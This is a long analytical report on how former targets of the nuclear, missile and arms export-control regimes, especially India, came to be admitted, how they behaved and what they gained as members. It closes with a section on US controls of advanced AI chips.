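In November 2016 the NSG's members met again in Vienna, where China set out a two-step process. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *NSG Launches Two-Step Intergovernmental Process* (2016), members should first agree on a formula for all states outside the NPT and only then consider individual countries. The formula had to be non-discriminatory and keep the NPT as the "cornerstone" of the system.

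This two-step approach is close to a permanent refusal, though it sounds reasonable. A formula that requires NPT membership excludes India. One loose enough to admit both India and Pakistan would have to overlook Khan's sales. One strict about past exports would admit only India, and China could reject it as discriminatory. Since the formula needs consensus, China can block it and prevent the second step without ever voting against India.

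The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Public Statement of the 2018 NSG Plenary* (2018) reported that discussions were "continuing" on both the applications and the general question. The chair's short statement after the July 2025 plenary in Cape Town, published by South Africa's Department of International Relations and Cooperation (2025), mentions neither India nor any application. In January 2026 CAPSS (2026), an Indian research institute, listed the same obstacles as before: the consensus rule, China, some European states and the NPT.

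India is still seeking membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Slovakia reaffirmed its "constructive approach" to the bid during Modi's visit to Bratislava on 15 June 2026 (The Tribune, *Slovakia reaffirms "constructive approach" for India's Nuclear Suppliers Group membership*). Four months earlier, India had joined Pax Silica, a US-led group on technology and AI supply chains (Combs 2026, *India joins Pax Silica as Trump insists 'nothing changes' in trade deal*). China is not a member of Pax Silica and had no veto over India's entry.

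### Why India got in

**India accepted the norms.** Nayan and Kolås describe India's entry into the MTCR as the end of a journey towards a common understanding with its members. The order of events supports them. India controlled chemical exports from 1993 and had a full control list by 2000, five years before the agreement with Bush and ten before Obama's offer. But these norms were about exports. India has never accepted the norm that would deny it nuclear weapons, and it subscribed to the Hague Code only when MTCR entry was weeks away. Indian writers often cite the country's "impeccable record", but Indian chemicals reached Iran and Iraq, as Sood himself mentions. India also gave up fairly little by restraining its exports, since it had no known nuclear customer to lose, whereas China had Pakistan.

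**Members bent the rules for a strategic partner.** The 2008 waiver is the best evidence for this reading, along with the change in American law and Obama's wish to see membership criteria evolve. Some critics thought Washington wanted reactor contracts for General Electric and Westinghouse. Sood rejects that and says the purpose was to change the relationship between the two countries, which comes close to conceding that India was favored for strategic reasons. The waiver was an exception, and the United States obtained it by pressing governments that had objected on principle. This reading fits the other three regimes less well, because India could meet their published criteria without an exemption, although the MTCR's members asked less of India than of Brazil.

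**India wanted access and status.** When it applied to the MTCR, India said that being outside the regime was hurting its space programme. An official familiar with the application told Arms Control Today that a main motive for joining the missile agreements was to strengthen India's NSG bid. Access does not explain the NSG bid well, because the waiver already allowed India to buy reactors and fuel. Sood concedes that NSG membership would have added nothing to those advantages and would have tacitly recognised India as a responsible nuclear power. A vote would also protect India against later rule changes, but he thinks its dozen supply agreements already make such changes unlikely.

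The status reading best explains why India applied, and the partnership reading best explains why members reconsidered. India's export controls were necessary but not sufficient. India had SCOMET in place by 2000, but the NSG took up trade with India only in 2005, after Bush made his promise. American support was not sufficient either, since the NSG did not admit India at its 2016 plenary in Seoul.

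The cartel account fits India poorly. India launched a satellite with its own rocket in 1980 and built most of its own reactors, so it could have become an outside supplier long before anyone proposed to admit it. For decades members responded to that ability with refusals. India sold little of what it could make, so admitting it would stop few sales, and when members did admit it they were rewarding restraint it had already shown.

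## Comparing joiners with states that were refused or never asked

Brazil, China and India each joined at least one regime, and studying only states that joined makes it easy to mistake a shared feature for a cause. All three could build rockets or reactors, for example, but so can North Korea, which no regime has admitted. Checking for this mistake requires asking the same questions about states that did not join.

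The table adds six former targets that joined and four states that remain outside. It lists each joiner under one club, chosen because that accession is informative, so Russia appears under Wassenaar although it also belongs to the MTCR and the NSG. A sponsor here means a leading member that used its influence on the state's behalf.

| State | Able to export the item? | Change of government or alliance | Programme given up | Powerful sponsor | Entry terms or present position |
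|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina (MTCR, 1993) | Partly; it was developing the Condor II missile | Elected government in 1983; turn towards the US after 1989 | Condor II | United States | End the missile |
| Brazil (MTCR, 1995) | Yes, but its arms sales had collapsed | Civilian government in 1985 | SS and MB/EE missiles | United States | End the missiles; keep the launcher |
| South Africa (MTCR, 1995) | Yes | Majority rule in 1994 | Nuclear weapons and space launcher | United States | End the launcher |
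| Russia (Wassenaar, 1996) | Yes, on a large scale | End of the Soviet Union in 1991 | None | United States | No new arms contracts with Iran; finish the old ones |
| Ukraine (MTCR, 1998) | Yes | Independence in 1991 | Nuclear warheads | United States | Drop a sale to Iran; keep Scud missiles |
| Poland and the Czech Republic (MTCR, 1998) | Barely | End of communist rule in 1989 and of the Warsaw Pact in 1991 | Soviet-made missiles | United States | Working export controls |
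| China (NSG, 2004) | Yes | None | None | United States | Promise to require full-scope safeguards; finish Chashma-2 |
| India (MTCR, 2016) | Yes, but it sold little | Partnership with the US from 2005 | None | United States | Export controls; keep its missiles |
| Pakistan | Yes | Several changes of government, with no change in nuclear policy | None | China, in the NSG only | NSG application of 2016 still undecided |
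| Israel | Yes | None; already close to the US | None | United States | Adherent to the MTCR |
| Iran | Yes | Revolution in 1979, away from the US | None | None | Outside all four |
| North Korea | Yes | None | None | None | Outside all four |

### What the joiners shared

The ability to export does not separate joiners from outsiders. All four outsiders have it, while two of the joiners, Poland and the Czech Republic, had mostly bought their missiles from the Soviet Union. NTI notes that all nine nuclear-armed states have missiles of considerable range. Only five of them belong to the MTCR. *Do Export Control Regimes Have Members They Really Need?* argues from the MTCR and NSG cases that many members have no relevant programmes, even civilian ones, and nothing to export. It recommends admitting only active exporters.

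A change of government comes closer to distinguishing the joiners, since seven of the nine had one. But China had none, and India changed its partners while keeping its political system. South Africa's white minority government dismantled its nuclear weapons and cancelled the launcher before it lost power in 1994. Iran also had a complete change of government, but this moved it away from the United States. Most joiners moved towards the regime's leading member, and a new government was only one way to do so.

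Six of the nine gave up a weapons programme. Russia, China and India did not, and they were the only ones with nuclear weapons when they joined. Ukraine had handed over its last Soviet warheads in 1996, two years before it entered the MTCR, but was allowed to keep its shorter-range Scuds. Existing members therefore demanded the most from the states least able to refuse.

American backing is the only condition that all nine joiners met, but Israel also had it and did not join, so backing may be necessary but is not sufficient. The column also risks circular reasoning, because if a state is counted as having a sponsor whenever somebody helped it get in, every joiner will have had one.

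### Argentina, Brazil and the order of events

Argentina is the closest match to Brazil. Both had military governments, secretive nuclear plants and missile projects, and both changed course in the same decade. *Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle 1999) summarises a workshop at which officials from both countries and the United States discussed why the two countries' nuclear policies changed. They agreed that the catalyst was diplomacy between the two neighbours, who had realised that suspicion about each other's nuclear plans was blocking better relations.

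Argentina and Brazil opened their nuclear programmes to each other in small steps. Argentina told Brazil about its uranium enrichment plant in 1983 before announcing it to the world, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987. The two presidents visited Argentina's uninspected plant together that July, and technical visits followed. In July 1992 a joint agency began to inspect plants in both countries that the IAEA did not cover. But the United States, Canada and Germany kept their nuclear export controls, so the two governments also accepted IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material.

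Denial therefore seems to have influenced the last step of a change that began for other reasons. It may have mattered more in Argentina, because the participants also stressed that after 1989 the government badly wanted better relations with Washington. Their account deserves some caution, since many of them had carried out the policies they were explaining. The Argentines and Brazilians also insisted that their programmes had been entirely peaceful, although Brazil had run a secret one since 1978 that some officers hoped would lead to a bomb.

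The reconciliation mattered again when Brazil applied to the MTCR. Argentina, which had joined two years earlier, could have vetoed its old rival's application but did not. India and Pakistan have never reconciled in this way, so each fears that the other will enter the NSG first.

### Missiles destroyed for a better chance

The Soviet Union had supplied ballistic missiles to its Warsaw Pact allies. When the pact dissolved in 1991, the allies still had the missiles but no longer had the war plans the missiles were meant for. MTCR members moved quickly to recruit them. According to Ozga, the members held a special meeting in Warsaw on 30 March 1992 for the new democracies of Eastern Europe. Hungary adopted the MTCR guidelines before becoming a member.

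Poland and the Czech Republic followed in 1998. The Arms Control Association reports that they destroyed their ballistic missiles partly to improve their chances of joining. This looks like a weak version of the entry test that Kydd described, because the missiles were ageing and neither country had an obvious use for them. Both were also candidates for NATO at the time and had good reason to please the same governments, so it is unclear how many missiles they would have destroyed for the MTCR alone.

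Slovakia inherited part of the same Czechoslovak arsenal as the Czech Republic, destroyed its missiles in 2000 with American help, and joined NATO in 2004. It is still outside the MTCR, and NTI lists it with Romania as an informal adherent. The Czech Republic gave up similar weapons and also joined NATO, so neither disarmament nor NATO membership explains why it became an MTCR member and Slovakia did not.

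Timing may explain it, because a candidate's chances depend on who is already a member when it applies, and the membership changed between 1992 and 2011. By NTI's count, the regime had 34 members in 2009 and has 35 today, with India the only addition. Members discussed further admissions in Buenos Aires in 2011 but did not reach consensus. Nine European Union countries remain outside, seven of them in NATO. NTI does not name the governments that objected, but Russia seems a likely one, since it had been reluctant to admit Estonia and Lithuania to the NSG in 2004.

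### Russia as a founder

Under COCOM, a member needed the others' agreement before selling a listed item to the Soviet bloc. After the members dissolved COCOM in 1994, they had to decide whether Russia should help write the rules of its successor. Without Russia, the new arrangement would have covered conventional arms but excluded one of the world's largest arms exporters.

The main obstacle was Russia's arms trade with Iran. On 30 June 1995 Vice President Al Gore and the Russian prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, signed a confidential agreement under which Russia would sign no new arms contracts with Iran and would complete its existing ones by the end of 1999. The United States would not impose the sanctions its law provided for, and it supported Russia as a founding member of what became the Wassenaar Arrangement. In the same month Washington agreed to support Russia's entry into the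 MTCR.

This was grandfathering with an end date, similar to the terms that China later received for its reactors in Pakistan. The promise lasted about five years. In late 2000, after the agreement became public, Russia told the United States that it would no longer keep the promise. By then Russia was a member of Wassenaar, which has no procedure for expelling members.

Russia's inclusion also affected Wassenaar's design. Under COCOM's veto rule, Moscow could have blocked Western sales to other countries, so each member instead kept control of all its own licensing decisions. The founders admitted the doubtful state first and settled for looser rules, which is the reverse of the order that the theory of starting small predicts.

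Three of the entries in the table depended partly on the applicant's dealings with Iran. Russia made its promise on arms. Ukraine cancelled a contract in March 1998 to supply turbines for Iran's reactor at Bushehr, and the United States then backed it for MTCR membership. China promised in 1997 to start no new nuclear projects with Iran, though it finished two existing ones. Ukraine, the weakest of the three, was the only one that had to abandon a signed contract. In each case the sponsor cared more about the applicant's dealings with Iran than about the applicant's own weapons.

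### The states outside

Israel has American support, a missile industry and export controls that follow the MTCR's guidelines, so on most readings of the table it should be a member. One explanation for its absence is that adherence already gives both sides most of what they want. American missile sanctions applied to trade between outsiders, so, as Ozga explains, it mattered greatly whether Washington recognised a state as an adherent. Washington recognised Israel after a bilateral agreement. Recognition protected Israel from sanctions, and members gained its restraint without giving it a veto. MTCR delegations have kept in touch with Israel, visiting in 2018 and 2020.

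A state can also remain an adherent for years without becoming a member. Kazakhstan said in 2009 that joining the MTCR was one of its foreign policy priorities. It became a formal adherent in 2017 but is still not a member.

Pakistan is the natural comparison with India, since both have nuclear weapons outside the NPT. MTCR delegations visited Pakistan in 2017 and 2018, and on the second visit officials there described new export control legislation, the kind of technical reform that India also made. But no leading MTCR member has backed Pakistan's membership, and the sales made by Khan's network give the others an easy reason to refuse. The table cannot show whether sponsorship or export record matters more, because India differed from Pakistan on both. Separating the two would require a state with a clean record and no sponsor, or one with a poor record and a sponsor. Russia and China come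 closest to the second case, since their export records were poor and American support still got them seats.

North Korea is the hardest case for the cartel account. In the 1990s it was selling ballistic missiles to Iran, Syria and Pakistan, so members had more to gain from its restraint than from that of almost any other outsider. Ozga records that Japan encouraged North Korea to adopt the MTCR guidelines, and American diplomats held talks with it between 1996 and 2000 about what it would accept in return for ending its exports. Neither effort included an offer of membership. Members were willing to bargain for restraint, but sharing intelligence and a veto with a government they regarded as an enemy would have harmed them more than its restraint would have helped.

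The cartel account is therefore better at predicting whom members will bargain with than whom they will admit. The screening account, which predicts the strictest terms for the states members doubt most, does worse. Poland and the Czech Republic, which few members doubted, destroyed missiles, while Russia and China were given time to finish their contracts. A state's strength explains its terms better than members' doubts about it do, although friendship also helped India enter easily.

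### Statistical studies of admission

Larger datasets can show whether friendship matters in general. The main work on this is *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) by Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, which examines the membership provisions of more than 300 organisations. Davis argues that these organisations resemble social clubs, whose members care about who else belongs as well as what the club does. Vague entry rules suit such clubs because they let members make entry easier for friends and harder for rivals.

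Davis and Pratt (2020), in *The forces of attraction*, test the argument on 231 economic organisations between 1949 and 2014. They chose economic bodies because security interests ought to matter less there. For each year they record whether each state belonged to each organisation, leaving out organisations open to any state and regional bodies outside the state's region. This produces 570,695 observations, and states were members in about 37 percent of them.

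Their basic equation is

probability of membership = logit⁻¹(a + b × alliances + c × other factors)

The inverse logit function, logit⁻¹, turns the sum in brackets into a probability. "Alliances" is the share of an organisation's members with which the state has a formal alliance. The other factors include trade with the members, national income, democracy and past military disputes. If b is positive, states allied with a larger share of the members are more likely to belong, even among states that trade equally with the members.

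They find that raising the share of members allied with a state by one standard deviation, from about 15 to 42 percent, raises that state's probability of membership by about 6 percentage points, from 35 to 41 percent. An alliance with the organisation's largest economy raises it by 12 points. Alliances also predict which states join after the organisation is founded, but not which states leave.

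Allies might resemble each other in ways the equation does not account for, so Davis and Pratt look at 68 states that gained or lost at least ten alliances in a single year. Over the next five years, these states were more likely to join organisations that contained their new allies and less likely to join those that contained their former allies. This is the best part of the evidence because it follows the same states through a change like Poland's move between blocs.

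Davis and Pratt then compare the two explanations directly, using a mixture model that fits one equation based on alliances and another based on trade, and estimates how likely each observation is to have come from either. About 44 percent of observations fit the alliance equation better, or 56 percent when the model uses ties with the leading economy instead of the average member. Davis and Pratt describe these as shares of membership decisions. That is generous, since the main sample counts every year of continued membership as a new decision, and they concede that states rarely reconsider membership in any given year.

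### How far the statistics reach the supplier regimes

This evidence does not cover the four regimes, because Davis and Pratt use organisations with a founding charter and an economic purpose, and the book covers only formal organisations. Comparisons between types of organisation give mixed indications of how strong the effect of alliances would be in the regimes. The effect is more than twice as large in security organisations as in economic ones. It is smallest in environmental organisations, which Davis and Pratt attribute to these having few benefits to give to friends. A supplier regime resembles security organisations in its subject and environmental ones in working by restraint. The effect is also smaller where an organisation has strict admission procedures, and the regimes' consensus rule is as strict as any.

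The measure of alignment fits former targets poorly. Only two of the nine joiners in the table, Argentina and Brazil, had a formal alliance with the United States when they entered, through the Rio Treaty of 1947. Poland and the Czech Republic joined NATO a year after they joined the MTCR. Israel has no formal alliance with the United States either. The estimates describe how clubs admit friendly states, but Russia, China and India are exceptions that need another explanation.

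Carnegie (2024), in *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, discusses the possibility that a leading state admits a rival in order to constrain it. She suggests that this motive may matter more in security organisations than in the economic ones that Davis mainly studies. She also warns that a rival may reform to gain entry and then backslide, when members have only weak tools left to stop it. Russia backslid in this way on its promise about Iran.

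Davis (2025) writes in *Who Joins the Club?* that allies join faster and on easier terms, and that technical reform is often not enough. India's record fits both claims. It had a full control list in 2000 but waited sixteen years to join, and then kept the missiles that Brazil had to give up. Russia and China do not fit her claim about terms, perhaps because the World Trade Organization could function without them for years, whereas a group of arms or reactor suppliers loses much of its purpose when a major supplier stays outside.

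One study, Heim's master's thesis *Explaining Regime Formation* (2003), does use regression to test whether shared liberal identity explains the Wassenaar Arrangement. It finds that identity explains the developed states well but the developing ones badly. This agrees with the table, in which shared values would have predicted Poland's membership much more easily than Russia's.

Stone's (2023) review, *Christina L. Davis. 2023. Discriminatory Clubs*, notes that outside the trade regime, Davis's data show when a state joined but not whether it had applied. This problem also affects the table. States that expect a refusal may never apply, so Iran's absence from the MTCR could reflect its own choice, the members' hostility, or its correct guess about that hostility. Since the MTCR keeps its deliberations confidential, outsiders learn of an application mainly when a government publicises it.

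### What a table of thirteen states can bear

Ten of these thirteen states, including all nine joiners, had American backing. If the backing had gone to ten states at random, all nine joiners would have received it only about once in 70 tries. This is weaker evidence for American sponsorship than it looks, because the calculation assumes that backing had nothing to do with how the states were chosen for the table. The table includes the non-joiners because they are well known, and a longer list that included Slovakia, Romania and Kazakhstan would weaken the pattern.

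The entries also affected one another. Argentina's turn made Brazil's easier, and Russia's sales to Brazil came up in the bargaining over both countries' entry. India's 2008 waiver encouraged Pakistan to demand the same treatment. Most joiners entered between 1993 and 1998, soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. The thirteen rows therefore provide far fewer than thirteen independent tests.

The hardest problem is that the United States sponsored every state that succeeded in joining, so the table cannot show whether a former target needs American support in particular or just a powerful backer. Washington had also led many of the earlier refusals, so a target usually had to win over the government that had done most to keep it out. No state in the table entered over American opposition, and China's MTCR application stalled while Washington opposed it. American support has not always been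 enough, most clearly in India's bid for the NSG.

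## Records of conduct and benefits after entry

American backing helped former targets join the regimes, but it is not evidence of how they behaved as members. Most of what members know about one another's exports is confidential, so outsiders have to judge members' conduct from public scores of export controls, lists of sanctioned firms and occasional prosecutions.

### Scoring a country's export controls

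The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, ranks the export controls of 200 countries and territories in *The Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2023/2024* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2024), using information from 2022 and 2023. Each can score up to 1,300 points across 104 indicators, most of which concern nuclear trade. Enforcement and the ability to stop money reaching weapons programmes are worth up to 400 points each, legislation and the ability to monitor trade up to 200 each, and international commitments, including regime membership, up to 100.

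| State | Regime membership | Rank of 200 | Total (of 1,300) | Legislation (of 200) | Monitoring (of 200) | Enforcement (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | None; follows MTCR and NSG guidelines | 39 | 883 | 175 | 154 | 226 |
| Brazil | MTCR, NSG | 50 | 793 | 188 | 159 | 276 |
| India | MTCR, Wassenaar, Australia Group | 54 | 780 | 189 | 159 | 250 |
| China | NSG | 94 | 578 | 197 | 162 | 58 |
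| Pakistan | None | 98 | 557 | 196 | 148 | 126 |
| Russia | MTCR, NSG, Wassenaar | 123 | 464 | 188 | 155 | −105 |

These six states have similar export controls on paper. China's score for legislation is one point below that of the United States and higher than Japan's or Canada's. Pakistan, which no regime has admitted, scores almost as high. One reason may be UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to control exports that could help others build weapons of mass destruction. China joined the NSG the same year, so its good laws cannot be credited to the NSG alone.

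The six differ much more in enforcement. China's low enforcement score is hard to blame on a lack of means, because it scores slightly higher than the United States for monitoring trade. Part of the low score comes from breaches of UN sanctions on North Korea. Albright and colleagues subtract points from countries involved in documented breaches, and China lost the most, roughly 65 points after weighting. It was involved in more than 15 breaches in a single year's reporting, some of them military, and had a similar record before then. Without the deduction, its enforcement score would still have been only about half of India's.

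American policy also affects the scores. The index rewards countries whose firms do not appear on American and European blacklists. In 2019 its compilers also took points from about two dozen countries under US and EU sanctions, including China and Russia, and have kept those deductions since. Citing both a low score and a long list of sanctioned firms therefore partly counts the same evidence twice.

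Regime membership also earns points, which could make entry itself look like an improvement, but the effect is small. After weighting, membership in the MTCR, the NSG or Wassenaar is worth about 6.5 points, and membership in the Australia Group about 4. Without its three memberships, India would score about 763 and rank 58th instead of 54th. The compilers warn against reading much into close ranks, so this difference is too small to matter.

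A statistical analysis in the same volume finds that NSG members and adherents also tend to have the laws and procedures that distinguish countries with working export controls from those without. Membership may improve a country's controls, or the NSG may admit countries whose controls are already good. A country can have good controls without joining. Singapore belongs to none of the four regimes and ranks fifth in the world, ahead of Germany and Japan.

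Some of the indicators are rough proxies. The compilers could not systematically find out whether firms can report their own export violations to the government, so they recorded whether taxpayers can correct their own returns, and gave the answer little weight. Because the index concentrates on trafficking, it is a poor guide to sales that a government itself approves, such as those of China's later reactors at Chashma.

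The index's main weakness for this report is that it has no scores from before entry. The first edition, *Peddling Peril Index (PPI) 2017* (Albright, Burkhard and colleagues, 2018), appeared 22 years after Brazil joined the MTCR and in the same month that India joined the Australia Group. A rise in a new member's score since then would not prove much either. The average for the main supplier states rose from 710 in that edition to 855 in the 2023/2024 one, so a state that gained 100 points over the same period would have improved less than its peers did on average. Some indicators have also changed between editions, so even that comparison is approximate.

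### Sanctions and prosecutions

The United States continued to sanction Chinese firms after China joined the NSG, but American officials were worried at the time mainly about missile and chemical technology, which the NSG does not cover. The sanctions show that joining the NSG did not improve China's conduct in areas covered by other regimes, but they do not show whether China kept its nuclear promises.

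India's case is different because the United States had eased most of its sanctions on India some 15 years before India joined any regime. Brazil's worrying sales had also largely ended before it joined, so a clean record afterwards would show little about the effect of membership.

Counts of blacklisted firms also depend on how widely a government draws its list. The US Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign firms and institutions that American exporters need a licence to supply. *Export Controls Beyond Security*, a Scowcroft issue brief, reports that the list grew from fewer than 1,000 entries in 2019 to about 3,300 in March 2025. Brazil, China and India joined no further regimes in those years, but the United States was extending its controls from military and nuclear technology to commercial goods such as semiconductors. A Chinese chip company could therefore be added to the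 list without any change in its behaviour.

India has drawn criticism over Russia since it joined the regimes. Strider's *Contested Ground* claims that more than 50,000 sensitive goods, including fibre-optic components and high-performance processors, have reached Russian defence companies through Indian supply chains since 2022, and that many of the goods came from Europe. Strider sells this kind of intelligence, and its figure has no independent confirmation. Even if the figure is right, it does not show that India broke its regime commitments. Russia is a fellow member of Wassenaar and the MTCR, and Western governments agreed their restrictions on Russia outside the regimes, so India's membership did not commit it to applying them.

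Prosecutions are even harder to interpret. A rise in cases may mean more smuggling or better policing, and a country that prosecutes nobody may have honest exporters or indifferent officials. Albright and colleagues took an increase in German arrests and raids over Russian sanctions as a sign of stronger enforcement, which seems right for Germany. By the same reasoning, China's first public fines for missile-related exports, in May 2004, would be a good sign, even though they also confirmed that Chinese firms had broken the rules.

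### What the new members gained

India's gains are the easiest to trace because the United States changed its licensing rules. In 2018 it gave India a status that lets American exporters ship many controlled goods there without applying for a licence each time. In January 2025 it removed Indian nuclear bodies from the Entity List.

The timing links the first change to entry, since India had joined two regimes around the turn of that year. But India was still outside the NSG, so Washington did not require membership in all four. Washington had also been loosening its controls on India since 2003. Entry probably gave American officials a justification for a step they already wanted to take.

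The second change has less to do with membership. It concerned nuclear organisations, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is the only one of the regimes that has not admitted India. The change also came more than 16 years after the NSG's waiver, which allowed the United States to sell to India but did not oblige it to shorten its blacklist.

Licence refusal rates can be a misleading measure of access. Suppose American firms apply for 100 licences to sell to a country and officials refuse 10. The country then gets an easier status, and 70 routine sales no longer need a licence. Officials refuse 9 of the 30 difficult applications that remain. The refusal rate has tripled from 10 to 30 percent, although access has improved. Firms also tend not to apply when they expect a refusal, so the rate before entry may be low partly because firms never attempted some sales.

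India wanted access for its space programme, room to build an arms industry, and recognition as a responsible nuclear power. It has gained some access and a good deal of recognition, though not the recognition an NSG seat would bring. *Export Controls* (2025), a memo from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, describes how India has balanced regime membership against strategic independence, which it protects through bilateral trade deals and domestic investment. The memo suggests that India's growing defence exports and American unilateralism could upset that balance.

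Both developments limit what can be learned from India's record so far. When India joined, it exported few sensitive goods, so the rules constrained it little. As its arms industry finds more foreign customers, it will have to refuse sales it would like to make, and its conduct then will be better evidence of what membership does. If Washington increasingly sets its controls alone, membership will give India less influence over the restrictions that matter to its firms.

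Brazil gained better relations with Washington, but it is not known to have obtained any foreign parts for the launcher it had hoped membership would help it build. China had little access left to gain by joining the NSG. Membership did not protect China from the American semiconductor controls that began in 2018, since the NSG has no authority over chips.

### How they used their seats

Brazil and India have taken on the ordinary duties of members. Brazil chaired the MTCR in 2009, and on 31 March 2023 MTCR members unanimously approved a Brazilian diplomat, Antonio José Vallim Guerreiro, as chair for 2023–2024. India chaired the Wassenaar plenary in 2023, about five years after joining. These posts are better evidence of acceptance than of power, because a chair cannot overrule a member.

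Brazil's foreign ministry used the announcement to promise a balance between controls and "the right to exchange, access and develop" missile technology for legitimate purposes, including space programmes. Brazil had wanted much the same thing before it joined. This is a mild form of the influence Selznick warned about, since nothing suggests that Brazil changed the guidelines or tried to block anyone.

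China has used its position in the NSG more forcefully to keep India out. Hiroshima for Peace, a website on disarmament, repeats reports that China will not accept India unless the group also admits Pakistan. Unlike Russia's vetoes, which affect what the regimes control, China's opposition affects who belongs to the NSG.

### Russia's vetoes

Russia's vetoes on new list items at the MTCR, the NSG and Wassenaar are arguably the regimes' most serious problem, according to SIPRI. Wassenaar has failed to adopt several major proposals for new items since 2022, and Albright and colleagues connect Russia's obstruction with its invasion of Ukraine that year. Other members are trying to keep military and dual-use goods from Russia, so it has little reason to help them restrict more goods. Existing controls remain in place, and the trouble has been over additions, as the theory of starting small predicts.

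SIPRI notes that negotiating additions to control lists is often slow even without a veto, so Russia is not responsible for every delay. *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime*, a late 2022 article from the Washington research institute CSIS, traces part of the difficulty to the idea of dual use itself. Many harmless-looking technologies have military applications, and governments hesitate to restrict their own exports for reasons they find vague. The Australia Group would be a useful comparison because Russia is not a member. If the group's lists have grown at their usual pace since 2022, Russia probably explains most of the trouble in the other three regimes.

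Members also competed for sales long before the war. When China began Project 909 in the 1990s to make its own semiconductors, Japanese, Dutch and German manufacturers quickly sold it sensitive chip-making equipment while American officials were still discussing whether to license their own firms' sales. Wassenaar had no rule to prevent such sales.

### Working around the veto

**National controls.** Wassenaar's members have continued to discuss technologies that they cannot add to its lists. SIPRI reports that they discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing), and that governments and the EU then adopted such controls themselves. More recently, on 30 October 2025, New Zealand introduced national controls on some dual-use technologies in materials processing, electronics and computers, according to the Chaudfontaine Newsletter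 (2025), an export-control bulletin from the University of Liège.

Russia can therefore keep an item off Wassenaar's common list, but it cannot stop other members from controlling the item themselves. These national controls have drawbacks. Wassenaar members report refusals of items on the common list, so they may not learn of a refusal under another member's purely national control. A member that has not adopted the control can sell the item without breaking any agreement. If 30 of Wassenaar's 42 members restricted a new machine tool, for example, a buyer could still try the other 12. Exporters face different rules in different countries, and governments lose some of the shared technical assessment that produced the common list.

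After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments agreed on strict export controls against it outside Wassenaar, including limits on the kinds of semiconductors used in many of its advanced weapons. CSIS found the early cooperation impressive but thought it was too soon to judge the effect on Russia's forces. The United States and the EU have also drawn up a common list of high-priority goods. These arrangements can name Russia as their target, which a regime cannot easily do while Russia is a member.

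**A replacement for Wassenaar.** CSIS proposed going further with a new coalition for advanced technology. It would share information on exports, coordinate enforcement and include Singapore, Israel and Taiwan, which have important chip industries but are not in Wassenaar. According to SIPRI, such proposals had made little progress four years later, and the old regimes were still functioning. Governments seem to have found it easier to copy one another's controls than to create a new institution.

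This partly fits the sequence that Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues described, in which a leading power loses control of an institution and moves to a smaller one. The most important new controls have moved outside the regimes, but no smaller club has replaced the regimes. The veto is also not the only reason the United States has disengaged. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced staff contacts with foreign governments. American officials could have kept attending despite Russia's vetoes, and their absence makes it harder for the remaining members to coordinate even informally.

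Russia helped found two of the three regimes, so it is an imperfect guide to how former targets behave, but its example shows how long the risk in a consensus rule can last. Russia joined Wassenaar in 1996, more than 25 years before the proposals that have failed since 2022. A member that cooperates for its first ten years, as Brazil did, may still use its veto after a war or a change of government.

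### What entry seems to change

Before joining a regime, countries tend to pass the laws it asks for, as Brazil and India did. Enforcement afterwards seems to depend more on what a government wants and can manage than on which regimes it belongs to, as the scores for Russia and China suggest.

Access to technology follows a similar pattern. Members gave India more access than they gave Brazil, although both joined the MTCR, because the United States wanted a closer partnership with India. Membership reliably brings only a vote and a veto, which take effect at once, while members can withhold technology from a newcomer for as long as they like. Members therefore have the most influence over a target's laws and exports before they admit it, and over its access to technology afterwards.

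## Observing today's chip controls: who is refused and who has been let in

The United States, rather than a group of states, decides who may buy the most advanced AI chips. It does so through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and administers most American export rules. BIS also claims authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, so a sale between two other countries may need an American licence. Brazil had to satisfy every member of the MTCR before it could join, whereas a state that wants AI chips has to satisfy only the United States, which can change its rules without anyone else's consent.

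### How the list of countries grew

BIS aimed its first major chip rule, of 7 October 2022, mainly at China and Macau. The rule covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking machines. It also limited what Americans could do to support such work abroad, even if they supplied no American goods. On 17 October 2023 BIS extended the licence requirement to more countries, because Chinese firms had been getting restricted goods through third countries. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) lists the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Vietnam among the additions. Another legal summary, Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), puts the total at 43 countries.

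BIS chose these countries using lists it already had. Its "D" groups mark countries of concern for particular reasons, and it now required licences for chip exports to three of them: D:1, D:4 (missile technology) and D:5 (American arms embargoes). Of the three, the UAE was only in D:4, so exports of AI chips there needed licences because of an older American worry about missiles.

The 2023 update also tightened controls on chip-making machines, apparently to match restrictions that Japan and the Netherlands had introduced. This is the closest the chip controls have come to a working supplier regime, because three countries that make the machines were restricting much the same equipment, each under its own law.

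### The tiers of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide and sorted countries into three groups. The 18 close partners in "Tier 1" got the easiest access. Countries under arms embargoes, including China, remained shut out. All other countries fell into a middle group with national quotas.

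Data-centre operators could apply for two forms of approved status. One let an operator place chips in many countries within geographic limits, and the other capped what it could install in a single country. BIS also controlled the weights of advanced AI models for the first time. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

India was in the middle group, although it had belonged to three supplier regimes for seven years. Many other members were also in that group. At least 17 of the MTCR's 35 members must have been outside Tier 1. Membership of the older regimes evidently did not give a country the best access to chips.

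Firms had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The administration kept licence requirements for most Gulf states but lifted them for others, including India and Malaysia, as Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports. India's quota therefore never took effect.

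For the next 18 months, the written rule still required a licence for every country, but BIS enforced it only for the three D groups, with some exceptions, and for companies based in D:5 countries or Macau, wherever they operated.

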